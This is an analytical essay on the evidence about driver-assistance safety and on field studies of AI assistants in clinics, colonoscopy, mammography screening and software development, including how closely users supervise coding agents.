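Evidence about how well the brakes work can narrow the range for *c* a little. If early AEB had halved front-to-rear crashes and drivers had taken no extra risk, PDL claims would have fallen by about 20%. The actual drop was smaller, which is consistent with a *c* of about 9%, but the weakness of those systems at higher speeds could also explain the difference. A *c* of 25% would require AEB to prevent nearly three quarters of front-to-rear crashes, which is hard to believe of the early systems.

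For Level 2, claims can't show even the net effect, because any harm from extra speeding would be as diluted as any benefit. By Elvik's formula, the 1.7% increase in speed would raise injury crashes by about 7% while the system is on. If drivers use it for half of their miles on roads that have 10% of all crashes, total injury crashes would rise by only about 0.35%.

Behavioural studies can measure that kind of change directly, but they are much too small to estimate crash rates. Forty drivers observed for four weeks provide about three years of driving. At the claim rate in the earlier Mazda example, we would expect about 0.2 collision claims, so IIHS could not observe the effect on deaths and had to calculate it from drivers' speeds.

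## Studies that film and log drivers

For its speeding study, IIHS lent people cars fitted with cameras and sensors and recorded how they drove. Researchers call this a naturalistic driving study. It can show what the driver was doing while lane centring was on, which claims and police reports leave out.

Researchers install cameras, GPS and a data logger in a car that the driver owns or borrows for a few weeks. The cameras film the driver, the instrument panel and the road, and the logger or the panel's icons show which systems are on. Trained coders use the video to mark when the driver eats, picks up a phone, looks away or lets go of the wheel. Because each person drives both with and without the system, the comparison isn't distorted by careful and careless people buying different cars.

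As in Tesla's mileage figures, drivers' choice of when to use assistance can still distort the results, because a clear motorway suits both lane centring and eating at the wheel. Volunteers also know they are being filmed, and coders have to discard much of the video shot in the dark.

Like the speeding study, these studies are too small to estimate crash rates, since the largest sample of Level 2 driving among them is 12,161 miles. They can only measure behaviour that might lead to crashes.

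### Volvo drivers over four weeks

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent two 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 people around Boston, for four weeks each. The Volvo's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, analysed 138.8 hours of this driving, all on motorways and similar roads. Pilot Assist was on for about 31 of those hours.

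Volvo updated the software twice during the trial. The first update kept the steering assistance on in more places, and the second made the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent. The researchers therefore split the drivers into three groups. The table shows how much of the time they spent on visual-manual tasks, which require the eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

| Drivers | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist on |
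|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, before either update | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| 10, between the updates | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| 9, after both updates | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

The first 20 drivers seem to have been careful with Pilot Assist for two weeks and then relaxed. But the jump to 24.7% is based on 36 minutes of driving. That amounts to about nine minutes, nearly all spent on things like eating and grooming, so a couple of long meals could account for the whole increase.

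The last nine drivers provide better evidence because they used Pilot Assist for 26 hours. They spent 32% of that time on visual-manual tasks, compared with 17% of their manual driving time, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first two weeks. The researchers had recruited these nine for their heavy motorway driving and emphasised the system's benefits more in their training, so the software may have had little to do with their behaviour.

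In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Reagan concluded that the technology was associated with more distraction in all three groups. The direction is right, at least for the last two weeks, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Drivers using ACC alone were mostly no more distracted than drivers with Pilot Assist on, which suggests that automatic steering frees people to do other things more than automatic speed control does.

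### Owners and newcomers

If drivers relax as they get used to a system, owners should be more distracted than people new to it. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, compared two groups of filmed drivers from the Washington, DC, area. One group was 30 people who owned cars with ACC and lane keeping, and the other was drivers with less experience of such systems.

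When both systems were on, the owners' odds of doing any secondary task were 50% higher, and their odds of doing one that required their eyes or hands were 80% higher, according to a 2020 fact sheet from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which published the research. The less experienced drivers, by contrast, were less likely to be distracted with the systems on, according to DBusiness' *Long-term use of advanced driver assistance technologies can result in disengaged drivers*.

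DBusiness also describes the owners as nearly twice as likely to drive distracted. If that restates the 80%, it goes too far, because odds are not probabilities. Suppose owners spent 30% of their manual driving on such tasks. The odds are then 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43, and raising them by 80% gives 0.77, which is a share of

$$\frac{0.77}{1 + 0.77} \approx 0.44$$

The owners would be distracted about 1.5 times as often, which is still a large increase.

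The two sets contain different people in different cars, and people who buy these systems may already have wanted to do other things while driving. The first 20 Volvo drivers make experience a more likely cause, because the same people changed within a month. Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI), where Dunn works, describe a learning phase that gives way to overtrust. In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues also found that drivers did secondary tasks more often with Level 2 on than with it available but off.

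Supervising driver assistance properly may take more mental effort than driving. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) trained 30 people, each on one of five Level 2 cars, and recorded their brain activity on two stretches of highway, then filmed them on their own commutes for six to eight weeks. Reagan and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which drivers who had practised for six weeks had a higher workload with the automation on than when driving manually. If supervising is harder, people who do it conscientiously on a test route may well stop when they are alone.

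### Learning the timing of a warning

Most Level 2 cars warn a driver who seems to have stopped paying attention. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied what drivers learn from these warnings. They lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 drivers who had never used partial automation and filmed them for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by sensing whether the driver was turning the steering wheel slightly.

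If Autopilot detected no turning force on the steering wheel, it began a fixed sequence of warnings. A small grey icon of hands on a wheel appeared on the central display, with a flashing blue light and a text instruction. After up to 15 seconds, the icon turned red and a tone sounded, followed by a double tone. Finally, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

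The drivers set off 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About 98% of them ended at the grey icon, usually because the driver nudged the wheel. Week by week, the numbers moved in opposite directions:

| | Week 1 (per 1,000 Autopilot miles) | Week 4 (per 1,000 Autopilot miles) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings that ended at the first stage | 262 | 331 | +26% |
| Warnings that escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |

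The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car's warnings before these became unpleasant. Around the first-stage warnings, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. Drivers also spent more of that time looking away from the road and doing other things. The warnings clearly changed behaviour, but drivers learned only to give the wheel a quick nudge every so often.

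The study includes no manual driving for comparison, and it covers only the warnings and the ten seconds before and after each one. In about a third of the first-stage cases, coders could not tell where the driver was looking. IIHS concedes that the effect on safety is hard to measure. Several short lapses may be less dangerous than one long one, unless they come so close together that the driver hardly watches the road between them.

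Both field trials appeared in journals in 2025, Mueller and colleagues' in May and Reagan and colleagues' in September. However, the cars date from 2017 and 2020, and Tesla was not yet using its cabin camera to monitor the driver in Autopilot.

### What owners say

Surveys reach far more people than cameras can and ask about beliefs, which video doesn't show. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) surveyed people who often used Level 2 systems. Respondents said that when the system was on, they more often did things they weren't supposed to do, and for longer. They believed this was safer than doing the same things while driving manually. They found the first reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts much more. The filmed Tesla drivers behaved as these answers would predict.

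Cicchino cites several other surveys in which the public, and even some owners, overestimated what these systems can do. Reagan and colleagues describe interviews in which some Tesla owners admitted to defeating the sensors so that the car would stop prompting them to steer, which meant they were using a supervised system as if it drove itself.

Surveys are a poor guide to how often drivers look away from the road. Few drivers could say what share of a motorway trip they spent looking at something else, and some would not want to say. Surveys of regular users also leave out everyone who tried the system and stopped using it. Video records the moments that drivers forget, but only for a few dozen people who agreed to be filmed.

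Videos posted by strangers are a third kind of evidence, and the weakest for estimating frequency. In Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cites an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos are good evidence that this happens, but they can't show whether it is becoming more common, because the count also depends on how many people film other cars and post the videos.

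### How a car checks on its driver

Driver monitoring systems infer attention from the driver's hands, head or eyes. A torque sensor measures whether the driver is turning the wheel, a capacitive sensor detects whether the driver is touching it, and a camera can track the driver's head or eyes.

Each method misses some inattentive drivers and flags some attentive ones. In about half of the first-stage warnings in the Tesla study, drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel but were not moving it enough to register. Sometimes they satisfied the sensor with a knee. Cameras can be less accurate in poor light or when the driver wears sunglasses or sits in an unusual posture, and they may mistake a glance at a mirror for distraction. A system set to catch every lapse will annoy attentive drivers, who may then stop using it.

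In March 2024 IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards on Level 2 systems. They judged how well a system prevents misuse, including how it monitors the driver and how its warnings work, and ignored how well the car steers or brakes. Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* gives the results for 14 systems from nine makers:

| Rating | Systems |
|---|---|
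| Good | None |
| Acceptable | Lexus Teammate with Advanced Drive |
| Marginal | GM Super Cruise; Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link |
| Poor | 11 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving and systems from BMW, Ford, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo |

IIHS wrote the standards itself because there were no federal ones. Every poorly rated system scored well on some part of the test, so the makers could have improved their ratings with technology already on sale. But the ratings assess a system's design, so a "good" rating would not by itself show that drivers pay more attention. IIHS said it would also test the software that Tesla revised after a recall.

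Cameras that monitor drivers do not guarantee their attention either. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In both, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a 2022 Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Collision Repair Mag quotes the agency's finding that Ford's monitoring "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction". KTVZ (2026) reports that one of the drivers was drunk and using a phone, and an attention reminder probably would not have made that driver safe. Ford said the investigation had found no defect in BlueCruise.

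### The Autopilot recall

US regulators have tried to make Tesla's safeguards stronger. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Autopilot had a safety defect. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. On December 12, 2023 Tesla filed a recall covering 2,031,220 cars, nearly all its cars on American roads. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) quotes Tesla's admission that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

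Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update. On the Model 3 and Model Y, it enlarged the attention warnings and moved them closer to the driver's line of sight, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose Autopilot for a week, normally after three forced disengagements. The update also added checks when drivers used the steering feature away from controlled-access highways or near traffic lights, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*.

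The filmed drivers give a rough idea of how many drivers the suspension would affect. Only four of the 14 were locked out during their month, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. If each lockout counted towards suspension, only that person would have lost Autopilot for a week. The suspension deals with the most reckless users but doesn't address the far more common habit of nudging the wheel and looking away again.

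On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened a follow-up inquiry, called a recall query, into whether the remedy was adequate. In the opening document, the agency listed 20 crashes and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In the agency's tests, the warnings began no earlier after the update than before.

By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure counts installations and does not measure whether drivers watch the road more. The opening document contains no finding on that question. In September 2026 Krishnamoorthi was still asking whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera or sunglasses or a hat interfere with it.

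NHTSA has opened other investigations into Full Self-Driving. One, from October 2025, concerns traffic violations. Another concerns poor visibility. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency moved the visibility investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026, which usually comes before a possible recall.

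### Why the claims do not show it

Drivers using Level 2 look away from the road more, but HLDI found no rise in claims. Dilution can hide a harm as easily as a benefit, and the Volvo data can be used to estimate how large any hidden harm could be.

Suppose that a driver busy with a visual-manual task is *r* times as likely to crash as an attentive one, and that the system itself prevents nothing. The nine heavy Pilot Assist users were busy for 17% of their manual driving and 32% of the time with the system on, so their crash risk while using it would change by a factor of

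$$\frac{0.68 + 0.32\,r}{0.83 + 0.17\,r}$$

Drivers had the system on for 35% of their motorway driving, and interstates have about 10% of all crashes. Multiplying the two percentages gives the change in total crashes.

| Risk when distracted (*r*) | Change in risk with the system on | Change in motorway crashes | Change in all crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +13% | +4% | +0.4% |
| 5 times | +36% | +12% | +1.2% |
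| 10 times | +53% | +19% | +1.9% |

Even the last row is well inside the interval from HLDI's 2021 study of the Rogue, so low use and safe roads are enough to explain why the claims data show no clear effect. Cicchino's police reports cover only motorway crashes, which removes some of the dilution. Her interval for BMWs extended to 17% more crashes, so it would narrowly exclude the last row but not the one above it. However, BMW owners may behave differently from the nine volunteers in Boston.

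Automatic braking, which halves rear-end crashes, may also prevent some crashes when drivers look away, and lane centring keeps the car on course during a glance at a phone. Reagan and colleagues accept that, other things being equal, eating a sandwich while driving should be safer with the system on than off. The calculation above leaves out this protection, so it probably overstates the harm.

AEB is weakest where an inattentive driver most needs it. Cicchino notes that it can struggle at high speeds and with trucks and motorcycles, and that ACC and lane centring use similar sensors, so if one system misses an obstacle, the other may well miss it too. In both BlueCruise crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked. BlueCruise also let drivers turn off automatic braking. IIHS described a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which a Tesla Model X sped up from 62 to about 71 mph and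 hit a barrier, with no hands detected on the wheel for the last six seconds.

If that is the pattern, inattention would add a few very violent crashes while the system kept preventing some ordinary ones, so claim frequency would barely change. The 13 fatal Autopilot crashes show that such violent crashes happen, but without a mileage figure they don't show that Autopilot caused more deaths than it prevented.

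These questions are harder to settle because there is little data. About 4% of registered US vehicles had both ACC and lane centring in 2022, by an HLDI estimate that Reagan and colleagues cite. That leaves few crashes to study, though it doesn't reduce the effect in the cars that have the system. Cars with driver-facing cameras already estimate where the driver is looking. If they also saved those estimates for the seconds before a crash, along with whether the system was on, researchers could compare crashes directly with ordinary driving. The NTSB has asked for federal rules on recording crash data in these cars, but there are none at present.

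## Field studies of AI assistants at work

Careful drivers are more likely to buy driver assistance, and this bias weakened nearly every study of it. A clinic or a software company can avoid the problem by choosing at random who gets an AI assistant. Where access wasn't randomised, researchers have compared the same people before and after they got an assistant, or analysed the maker's usage logs.

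### An error checker in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. In January 2025 it gave about half of its clinicians AI Consult, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. AI Consult reads the electronic record while the clinician fills it in, then shows a green tick, a yellow bell with optional advice, or a red pop-up for a safety-critical problem. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it. AI Consult is more like AEB than lane centring, because it runs during every visit and interrupts only when something seems wrong.

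*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians with and without access to AI Consult, at 15 clinics over 11 weeks. Penda randomly chose which clinicians at each clinic got access. AI Consult also ran for the clinicians without access but hid its output from them, so the researchers knew which of those clinicians' visits would have set off an alert. The equivalent for cars would be a record of every moment when AEB would have braked in a car that lacked it, which insurers don't have.

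A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table covers March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Reduction (95% interval) | Reduction in the first month |
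|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) | 17% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) | 6%, not significant |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7% to 18%) | 4%, not significant |

Random assignment makes it unlikely that better clinicians account for these differences, and adjusting for clinician and clinic barely changed the figures for diagnosis and treatment. But the panel of doctors rated the clinicians' notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asked about a symptom but did not record the answer could look careless to the panel. So some of the improvement is probably better note-taking, especially in history-taking, where the reduction was largest. Visits also took longer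 with the tool (a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0), and the extra time alone might have reduced mistakes.

When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. Such disagreement usually makes a real effect look smaller, so it does not count against the finding.

The tool's effect was larger in visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, where diagnostic errors fell by 32%, twice the reduction across all visits. The result for all visits is again diluted, but the researchers could partly correct for this because hidden alerts identified similar visits in the comparison group. The match is imperfect because clinicians with the tool learned to avoid red alerts, so the visits that still triggered one may have been harder.

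### Getting clinicians to use it

At first, clinicians often ignored the alerts. In 35% to 40% of visits, the tool's last assessment of some part of the record was still red, and the rate was about the same for clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda fixed a fault that had slowed the software. It then appointed a respected clinician at each site to coach the others, and showed all users how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest.

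The tool also reduced errors in history-taking, diagnosis and treatment by more in this period than in the first month, though not errors in tests ordered (10%, against 14% in the first month). Korom and colleagues treat this as evidence for active support. They may well be right, but although the study was randomised, the comparison between the two periods is before-and-after. Penda began the support at every clinic at about the same time, so its effect can't be separated from that of faster software or a month's practice.

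Clinicians with the tool also made fewer of the mistakes that trigger alerts. The share of their visits in which the first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the share among other clinicians did not fall. Those with the tool could have learned to satisfy the checker without improving, much as the filmed Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel. But the blinded doctors also found fewer errors, so real learning is the better explanation.

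The tool's effect on patients' recovery is much less certain. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, and 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 38% of patients answered. Patients' later behaviour is a poor guide too. Patients who had received an inappropriate medicine, in the panel's judgement, were less likely to seek care elsewhere (8% against 12%), perhaps because they had got the prescription they wanted.

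Staff filed 12 safety reports, seven about patients in the AI group and five about the others. One patient in each group died. AI Consult had produced red alerts for both that might have helped, but one clinician had no access to them and the other may not have seen them, because alerts did not appear reliably early in the rollout. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Twelve voluntary reports from almost 40,000 visits are far too few to compare the groups, and they leave out any harm that nobody noticed or reported. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

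### A trial that counted treatment failures

A second trial in Penda's clinics measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 patients seen between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it.

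The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjusting for clinic and clinician the odds of failure were 23% lower, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Uneven numbers of patients can explain the reversal. At the Zimmerman clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If Zimmerman's patients were sicker, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. Because the trial randomised 103 clinicians rather than its 9,347 patients, the groups could be less balanced, and the result depends more on adjustment than the number of patients suggests. The estimate favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, which is mildly encouraging.

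The notes improved again. A panel that reviewed 2,000 visits found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan 71% higher. The panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice attached to red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% somewhat or clearly unsafe. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the panel thought their choice justified in just 28%. Penda's managers had encouraged clinicians to use the tool in March, but nobody was doing so this time.

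Better notes could easily lead to almost no visible change in patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, and only about 2% of these patients had a treatment failure. Suppose, for illustration, that different care could have prevented a third of the failures, that clinicians acted on the right advice half of the time, and that doing so worked half of the time. Failures would then fall by about 8% (0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5), or fewer than two per 1,000 patients. The trial's estimate of the change ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

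More serious harm was even rarer, with 14 patients in the AI group dying or going to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction in those events, a trial would need about 60,000 patients in each group, and more to allow for differences between clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest effects on rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

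The first study, which ended four days before this one began, may also have contaminated the control group. If Penda drew new groups, about half of the clinicians without the tool would already have had 11 weeks of practice with it. Anything they had learned would make the tool look less useful than it is. Even so, a large benefit to patients within 14 days is unlikely.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

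An assistant can also change how well people work without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen have raised this rate in many randomised trials.

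Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to detect polyps in late 2021, on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards. The same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed both sets. The share of colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

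A before-and-after comparison counts the effects of any other changes as effects of the new tool, which was a risk in HLDI's study of Teslas before and after October 2015. Poland made a large change when it suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free slots from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argued that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by itself. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning,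 lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations.

Patients in the later period were a little younger, and doctors found adenomas in 15% of patients under 60, against 36% of older ones. The later period also had more men, who have more adenomas. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period, so neither explains the drop. But for more than a third of the patients, the records don't give the reason for the colonoscopy, and no regression can adjust for that.

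The study would have been much stronger if the centres had introduced the AI several months apart. Researchers could then have compared centres that had the tool with those still waiting for it in the same month. A nationwide change such as the January suspension would have affected both groups, so its effect could have been separated from the AI's. The four centres started on different days, but all between 25 November and 14 December, so the suspension came soon after the AI arrived at each of them.

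It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), and they found six cancers before and eight after. The drop was mainly in less dangerous growths, although these counts are too small to rule out a drop in dangerous ones too.

Detection was 25.3% on days with AI, 2.9 points higher than on days without it but 3.1 points lower than before the AI arrived. A trial that alternates the AI on and off measures only the first difference. If the AI made doctors less attentive on days without it, the lost attention would look like a benefit of the AI. The same could happen in Tesla's comparison of miles with FSD on and off. If long use of FSD made people worse at driving manually, their manual crash rate would go up and FSD would look safer.

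A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
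| 6 with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped only the less experienced doctors, and after adjustment neither group ended better or worse than it started. The experienced doctors are the fairer comparison with the Polish ones. Their odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish interval ran from 47% to 11% lower, so a drop in the odds of around 15% or 20% would fit both studies.

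The Norwegian trial could have missed a loss of skill for two reasons. It counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, and the drop in the Polish study seems to have been mainly in less advanced growths, which tend to be smaller. Also, the less experienced doctors took about 17 months to get from the first phase to the last. Doctors at that stage would normally improve in that time, so a flat result may combine learning with deskilling. The evidence that a few months of using AI makes experienced doctors worse is weak, but neither study rules it out.

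### A mammography trial that counted missed cancers

Screening can be studied with a stronger design and an outcome closer to harm. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard mammography screening, in which two radiologists read every image, or to screening with AI. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each image, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

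The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 cases) and 1.76 without it (about 93 cases), a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse, with the limit set in advance at a rate 20% higher. The top of the confidence interval, 18% higher, is just inside that limit. AI also reduced the radiologists' workload, so an equal result would already have been useful.

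The share of cancers that screening caught rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Together with the number of interval cancers, those shares imply that screening found about 262 cancers without AI and 338 with it. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer that surfaced later, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have become dangerous later and others might never have caused trouble, but the trial's results aren't yet enough to tell which are which.

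The trial avoids most of the weaknesses of the Polish study. It assigned women to AI at random, screened both groups over the same period, and used AI on every image in the AI group, so nobody had to estimate how much it was used. It did not test how well the radiologists read images without AI after getting used to it, so it can't show whether AI deskilled them. The last women joined in December 2022, but the results appeared only in January 2026, when hospitals could already buy newer software.

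### Developers who would not work without AI

The best-known field experiments on AI in software measured speed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 real tasks. Tasks done with AI took an estimated 19% longer, and Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives an interval of 2% to 39%. Dubach notes that the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster. A gap that wide is a reason to discount surveys of users, including the one in which every responding Penda clinician with AI Consult thought it had improved their care.

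METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. According to Dubach, it covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) called the results unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason.

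A randomised trial gives an unbiased comparison only for the tasks that enter it. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on 40 of them and does nothing for the other 60. The true saving is 20%. If the developer keeps back half of the 40 to avoid doing them by hand, the trial includes 80 tasks, of which AI speeds up 20, and the measured saving is 12.5%. The developers who refuse to take part are probably those who gain most, which lowers the estimate further. METR thought developers were probably getting a larger speed-up by early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

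Virtually every new car has AEB, so HLDI is losing its comparison cars. A trial can lose its comparison tasks much faster when people won't give up the tool, as happened to METR. METR also had trouble timing developers who ran several agents at once, since they might spend the same hour on three tasks.

Even a perfect measurement of speed would not show whether AI-assisted code is safe. A developer who finishes in half the time but leaves in a security hole scores well, and the hole may be found months later, when someone else is responsible for the code. Speed can also increase total harm even when each piece of work is no worse than before. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that business customers who let Claude Code, its agent for writing and running code, work without asking permission at each step submit about 25% more changes for review. If each change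 were as likely to cause a failure as before, failures would also rise by about 25%. Each change would have to be 20% less likely to cause a failure (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.80) to keep the total the same.

Peltzman's work on drivers and Wilde's on travellers both raise the question of whether to count harm per unit of activity or per person. A study of AI-assisted code would need both measures, and would need to keep counting failures long after the developer has moved on to other work. METR's trials recorded how long tasks took, which doesn't measure harm.

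### Logs of coding agents

Makers of AI agents have much better records of use than insurers do. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and put average use at 20 hours a week. Session logs like these could provide a measure of exposure, which claims studies of Level 2 systems lack, because they show when the agent was working and for how long.

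Anthropic's earlier log study looked at how closely people supervise Claude Code, which normally asks the user to approve each action but lets users approve everything automatically. According to jc-aiwiki, which summarises the study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 or more used it over 40% of the time. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

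The rise in automatic approval resembles what cameras recorded in cars, where some drivers relaxed their supervision within a month. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reprinted in The Greek Courier, describes a "steady accumulation of trust" but acknowledges that part of the rise may be users setting the product up as they prefer. The data covered users who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February 2026 was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may also have been keener on automatic approval from the start, and people who disliked working that way may have stopped before reaching 750 sessions. Following the same users from their first session would separate changes in their behaviour from differences between users, as the Volvo study did for drivers.

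Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for newcomers. This may only reflect a change in how they objected, rather than closer supervision, because someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while someone on automatic approval has to interrupt.

Manual approval is not necessarily good supervision either. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission requests, and took this as a sign that reviewing them can become a habit. This is plausible, but we can't infer it from the approval rate alone. If 10 of every 1,000 requested actions would do damage, a user who refuses 30 might catch all 10 or none, and the approval rate would be 97% either way. To judge the supervision, we need to know which actions were harmful.

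Anthropic has since made automatic handling of these requests, which it calls auto mode, the default on several of its plans. It reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Like Tesla with FSD, Anthropic sells the product and holds the data on both sides of the comparison, so outside checks would be very useful. The new default will also raise the share of people using automatic approval in the logs, whether or not they trust the agent more. The same happens with lane departure systems that are harder to switch off.

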